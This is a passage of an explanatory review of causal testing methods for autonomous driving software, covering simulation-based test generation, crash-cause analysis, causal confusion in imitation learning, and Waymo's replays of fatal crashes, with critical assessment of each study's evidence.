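| SAMOTA | None | 2 | 9.10 |
| Random | None | 2 | 5.25 |
| FITEST | None | 2 | 4.90 |
| MOSA | None | 2 | 4.50 |

With 100 starting tests, CART found significantly more violations than any other method. It also found violations of more requirements, but its lead over SAMOTA with the same 100 tests was just short of significant (p = 0.055). With 39 starting tests, CART was not significantly better than SAMOTA on either measure. Almost all of CART's 13.65 violations concerned two requirements, avoiding other vehicles and arriving in time. Its tests in those sessions were also less varied than SAMOTA's, so some of them may have exposed the same fault.

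Every violation is a real failure of the software in the simulator, because CART ran the test. But causal reasoning may not explain CART's lead. Giamattei and colleagues illustrate its value with road type, a confounder that affects both the target speed and the distance from the lane centre. But the target speed is an input that the tester sets. If the starting tests assign every input at random, a causal model can only remove correlations that arise by chance or because CART chooses later tests for being close to failure.

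CART also searches differently from SAMOTA, so a fairer experiment would keep CART's search and replace only its causal model with a predictive one. When the researchers compared the models alone, CART's model predicted how close each test came to failure with an error of about 5%, compared with 15% for SAMOTA's, although SAMOTA's model ranked the tests slightly better.

Giamattei and colleagues list ten tests in which the car came too close to other vehicles, nine of them with a two-wheeler nearby, and suggest that the software may be poor at detecting two-wheelers. Their test method is good, but these counts are weak evidence for that diagnosis, because the tests have three separate yes-or-no inputs for two-wheelers: in front, in the next lane and in the opposite lane. If each were "yes" half the time, seven out of eight tests would include a two-wheeler anyway. Rerunning the nine scenarios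 without the two-wheelers would test the diagnosis directly and take less than an hour and a half.

### ACAV: finding causes in a crash recording

In *ACAV*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) start from a recording of a simulated crash and look for the software events that led to it. They applied their tool to Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo has separate modules that detect other road users, predict their movements, plan a path and control the car, so a mistake in one module can cause problems in another.

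ACAV first shortens the recording. It divides the recording into frames of 0.08 seconds and describes the surroundings, nearby traffic and the software's current plan in each. It then groups the frames into segments, using a weighted vote over changes in these descriptions to set the boundaries. ACAV discards segments in which more than 80% of the frames have no junction, crossing, stop sign or relevant road user. This removed 62% of the frames before the crashes and kept 94% of the safety-critical ones. In one example, it reduced 17 seconds of recording to 4 seconds.

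Rules drawn from California's driver handbook and traffic laws then flag risky frames, such as those in which the software decides to overtake at a junction. Because the recording shows what the other road users did next, ACAV can compare their actual movements with the software's predictions and plans. It checks for five kinds of error in order:

1. The software treated a relevant road user as one to ignore.
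2. It predicted the wrong path for that road user.
3. It made an unsafe decision, such as overtaking.
4. It planned an unsafe speed.
5. The plan was safe, but the car did not follow it, for example because it skidded.

ACAV found at least one such event in 103 of 110 recordings (93.6%). The crashes in the other seven were light scrapes. It found unsafe speed plans in 67 recordings, wrong path predictions in 51, wrong priorities in 26 and unsafe decisions in 17. It found loss of control in all 103. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues attribute this to the weather, since every crash happened in rain or snow.

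These events are candidate causes, because ACAV infers them from a single recording and does not rerun the crash with the suspected event changed. The car may also have skidded on many wet drives that ended safely, so finding a skid in every crash does not show that skidding caused any of them. Repeating the 110 scenarios on dry roads would show how many of the crashes happen only on a slippery surface.

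A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers inserted eight types of fault into Apollo, collected 1,206 crash recordings, and checked whether ACAV identified the right events. It did so in 1,064 (88%), with an accuracy of 96% for prediction faults and 86% for planning faults. The researchers knew which fault each version contained, but Apollo also crashed without these faults, so some of the crashes might have happened anyway. They also counted an event as the main cause if it lasted much longer than the others, although a brief failure to brake can matter more than a long period of driving slightly too fast. Rerunning each scenario without the fault would show whether the fault was necessary for the crash.

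### Causal confusion: better predictions, worse driving

Many driving models learn by imitation, training on recordings of human drivers to predict the driver's next action from sensor data. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) explain in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* how such a model can predict well and still drive badly. In their example, the camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, although it is braking that turns on the light.

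Suppose a driver brakes ten times in a 1,000-frame recording, for ten frames each time, and the light comes on and goes off one frame late. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each braking episode and the first frame after it. That makes 20 errors, so the rule is 98% accurate. But when the rule controls the car, the light is off at the start, so the car doesn't brake and the light stays off. Testing the rule on held-out recordings cannot reveal this problem, because a human does the braking in them.

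The dashboard light is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also report measured results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two models to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The models were identical except that one also received the car's past positions, which contain clues to the driver's previous actions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
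| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the distances support the same conclusion. In de Haan and colleagues' own experiments, adding the previous action to the inputs made learners perform worse in simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the learner with this extra input predicted the expert's moves better but scored lower when it played.

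Their remedy is to find out by intervention which inputs the learner should use. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible subsets, more than a billion for 30 inputs. They train one network to work with any subset by hiding inputs at random. The network then acts with different subsets visible, and a linear regression relates its total reward R to the choice of inputs:

R ≈ b + Σ wᵢGᵢ

where Gᵢ is 1 if input i is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Inputs that lower the reward get negative weights and drop out, so there is no need to try every subset. A second version asks an expert what to do in the situations where the different subsets lead to the most disagreement.

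The first version identified the right inputs in both control tasks within tens of trial runs. It restored the learner's performance to its level without the misleading input in Pong and one other Atari game. The researchers did not test the remedy on driving, where such trial and error would be too dangerous outside a simulator.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues had added the misleading variable by hand. It addresses the narrower problem of learners that copy the previous action, and its method needs no trial runs during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues intervene only on the starting state of each run. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert, but they demonstrate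 it only on balancing a pole and moving a simple robot arm.

### Do current driving models have the same problem?

Newer "end-to-end" models use a single trainable system to turn camera images into a planned path. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) gave one of these models, VAD, false speed readings to test how much it relies on the car's own speed. Their alternative, AdaptiveAD, plans one path mainly from the scene and another mainly from the car's motion, then combines them. The table gives the average distance, over the next three seconds, between the planned path and the human driver's.

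| Speed reading | VAD | AdaptiveAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 0.47 m |
| Half the true speed | 3.05 m | 2.41 m |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 4.08 m |
| 100 m/s | 14.93 m | 5.06 m |

Tang and colleagues conclude that AdaptiveAD relies much less on the speed reading than VAD does. But when the reading is zero, both models' errors grow about ninefold, and AdaptiveAD's relative advantage is large only at an unrealistic reading of 100 m/s. In their tests in a simulator where the car follows the model's planned path, a reading of zero cut the share of successful drives from 16.9% to 3.5% for VAD and from 19.2% to 5.8% for AdaptiveAD.

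The experiment shows that the speed reading affects the plan, but this is not necessarily a mistake, because a moving car and a stationary one need different paths. A more informative test would keep the speed the same and change something in the scene that should affect the plan.

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, ran a test of this kind on vision-language models, which take in video and answer in words. They trained five small open models on crash videos to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. They then edited the frames before each collision to hide the object that caused it, an irrelevant object or a patch of background. People changed their decisions mainly when the causal object was hidden. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, changed its decision in 45.7% of cases with the causal object hidden, 45.7% with the irrelevant object hidden and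 45.8% with the background patch hidden, and most of the others also showed little difference. Random variation in the models' answers may account for many of the changes, but a model that relied on the causal object should still have changed its decision more often when that object was hidden.

Some researchers have tried to improve driving models by training them to reason about counterfactuals before they decide, for example by stating that a crash would not have happened without a certain car. In Oh and Lee's experiments, this training made the models more cautious but no better at identifying the causal object. On ordinary videos without a crash, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's rate of unnecessary stopping or slowing rose from 25% to 69%.

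A separate test on normal driving suggests why counterfactual training can still improve benchmark scores. When the human driver moved at least 0.3 metres sideways, a model trained this way planned such a move in 6% of cases, compared with 18% for a model without the training. Most of the recorded driving is straight ahead, so a model that rarely turns can have a low average error.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) labels which visible objects influence the car and which are only distractors, asks models causal questions about them, and checks how the planned path responds when the scene changes. According to Oh and Lee, it found that models' accuracy on the causal questions was uncorrelated with the accuracy of their paths. A good verbal explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model's plan depends on the objects that influence the car.

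These results come from research models and may not apply to the software in commercial vehicles. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes several other remedies available to developers, including randomly hiding past motion during training and letting a model learn by trial and error in reconstructed scenes, where its actions affect what happens next.

### Replaying fatal human crashes

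Simulation can also put driving software into crashes that human drivers had. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) did this with Waymo's software, using fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, in an area where Waymo later ran its taxi service. They all worked for Waymo, and Axios' *Waymo study* (2021) described the study's release as an attempt to prove that the company's robot drivers are safer than humans.

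Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) describes simulations of 72 crashes. The researchers replaced the driver who started the crash with the software and, where a second vehicle was involved, ran a separate simulation with the software driving that vehicle. Safe Car News' reprint of Waymo's account, *Waymo simulates how autonomous cars prevent fatal collisions*, gives a total of 91 simulations, 52 of them with the software in place of the driver who started the crash.

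| Driver replaced by the software | Simulations | Crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The one who started the crash | 52 | All |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | An estimated 82% |

Waymo reports that the software avoided the crash or made it less severe in every simulation except those in which another vehicle struck the car the software was driving from behind.

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because drivers who start fatal crashes have often been drinking, speeding or running red lights. Replacing them with a sober, attentive human would also prevent many of the crashes. The second row is more informative because the software had to respond to someone else's mistake.

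The replays are also limited to 72 crashes in which human driving ended in a death, so they can show crashes that the software would prevent, but not crashes it would cause on trips that human drivers complete safely. If the software prevented all 72 deaths but caused 80 on other trips, the replays would show only the 72 it prevented. Crash rates per mile reflect both effects, so they are better evidence of overall safety.

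### From the simulator to the road

A simulated experiment measures a causal effect inside the simulator. The effect on the road may differ if the simulator leaves out a relevant cause. If its programmers did not include glare from a low sun, for example, no test will find a failure caused by glare. Errors in the physics can also distort the results. A simulator with too little tyre grip, for instance, would make cars skid too often. Giamattei and colleagues looked for physically impossible scenarios among their tests and found none, but this check cannot reveal causes that are missing from every scenario. They acknowledge that how well simulators represent real driving is still an open question.

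Other road users may also react unrealistically. In some replays they follow their recorded paths whatever the software does. If the software brakes earlier than the original driver did, a following car may run into the software's car, although a real driver would have slowed down. Simulated drivers who always give way would cause the opposite error by hiding dangerous decisions by the software. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues left out 21 of their 131 simulated crashes because another vehicle had hit the software's car from behind or the software's car had already stopped at its destination. They suggest making the simulated traffic behave more intelligently.

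Even a perfect simulator would not show how often each situation occurs on the road. The overall crash rate per trip is

P(crash) = Σ P(crash | do(C = c)) · P(C = c)

where the sum runs over situations c, each trip counts as one situation, and P(C = c) is the share of real trips on which that situation arises. Simulation estimates the first factor. Suppose the software crashes in 20% of tests with a cyclist at an icy junction, but in only 1% of tests with a car merging from a side road. If the first situation arises on one trip in 100,000 and the second on one in 100, they cause 2 and 100 crashes per million trips. A method that searches for failures, like CART, would concentrate on the icy junction, although fixing the merging problem would prevent 50 times as many crashes. To estimate the second factor, developers need records of ordinary driving, including the trips without a crash that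 accident databases leave out.
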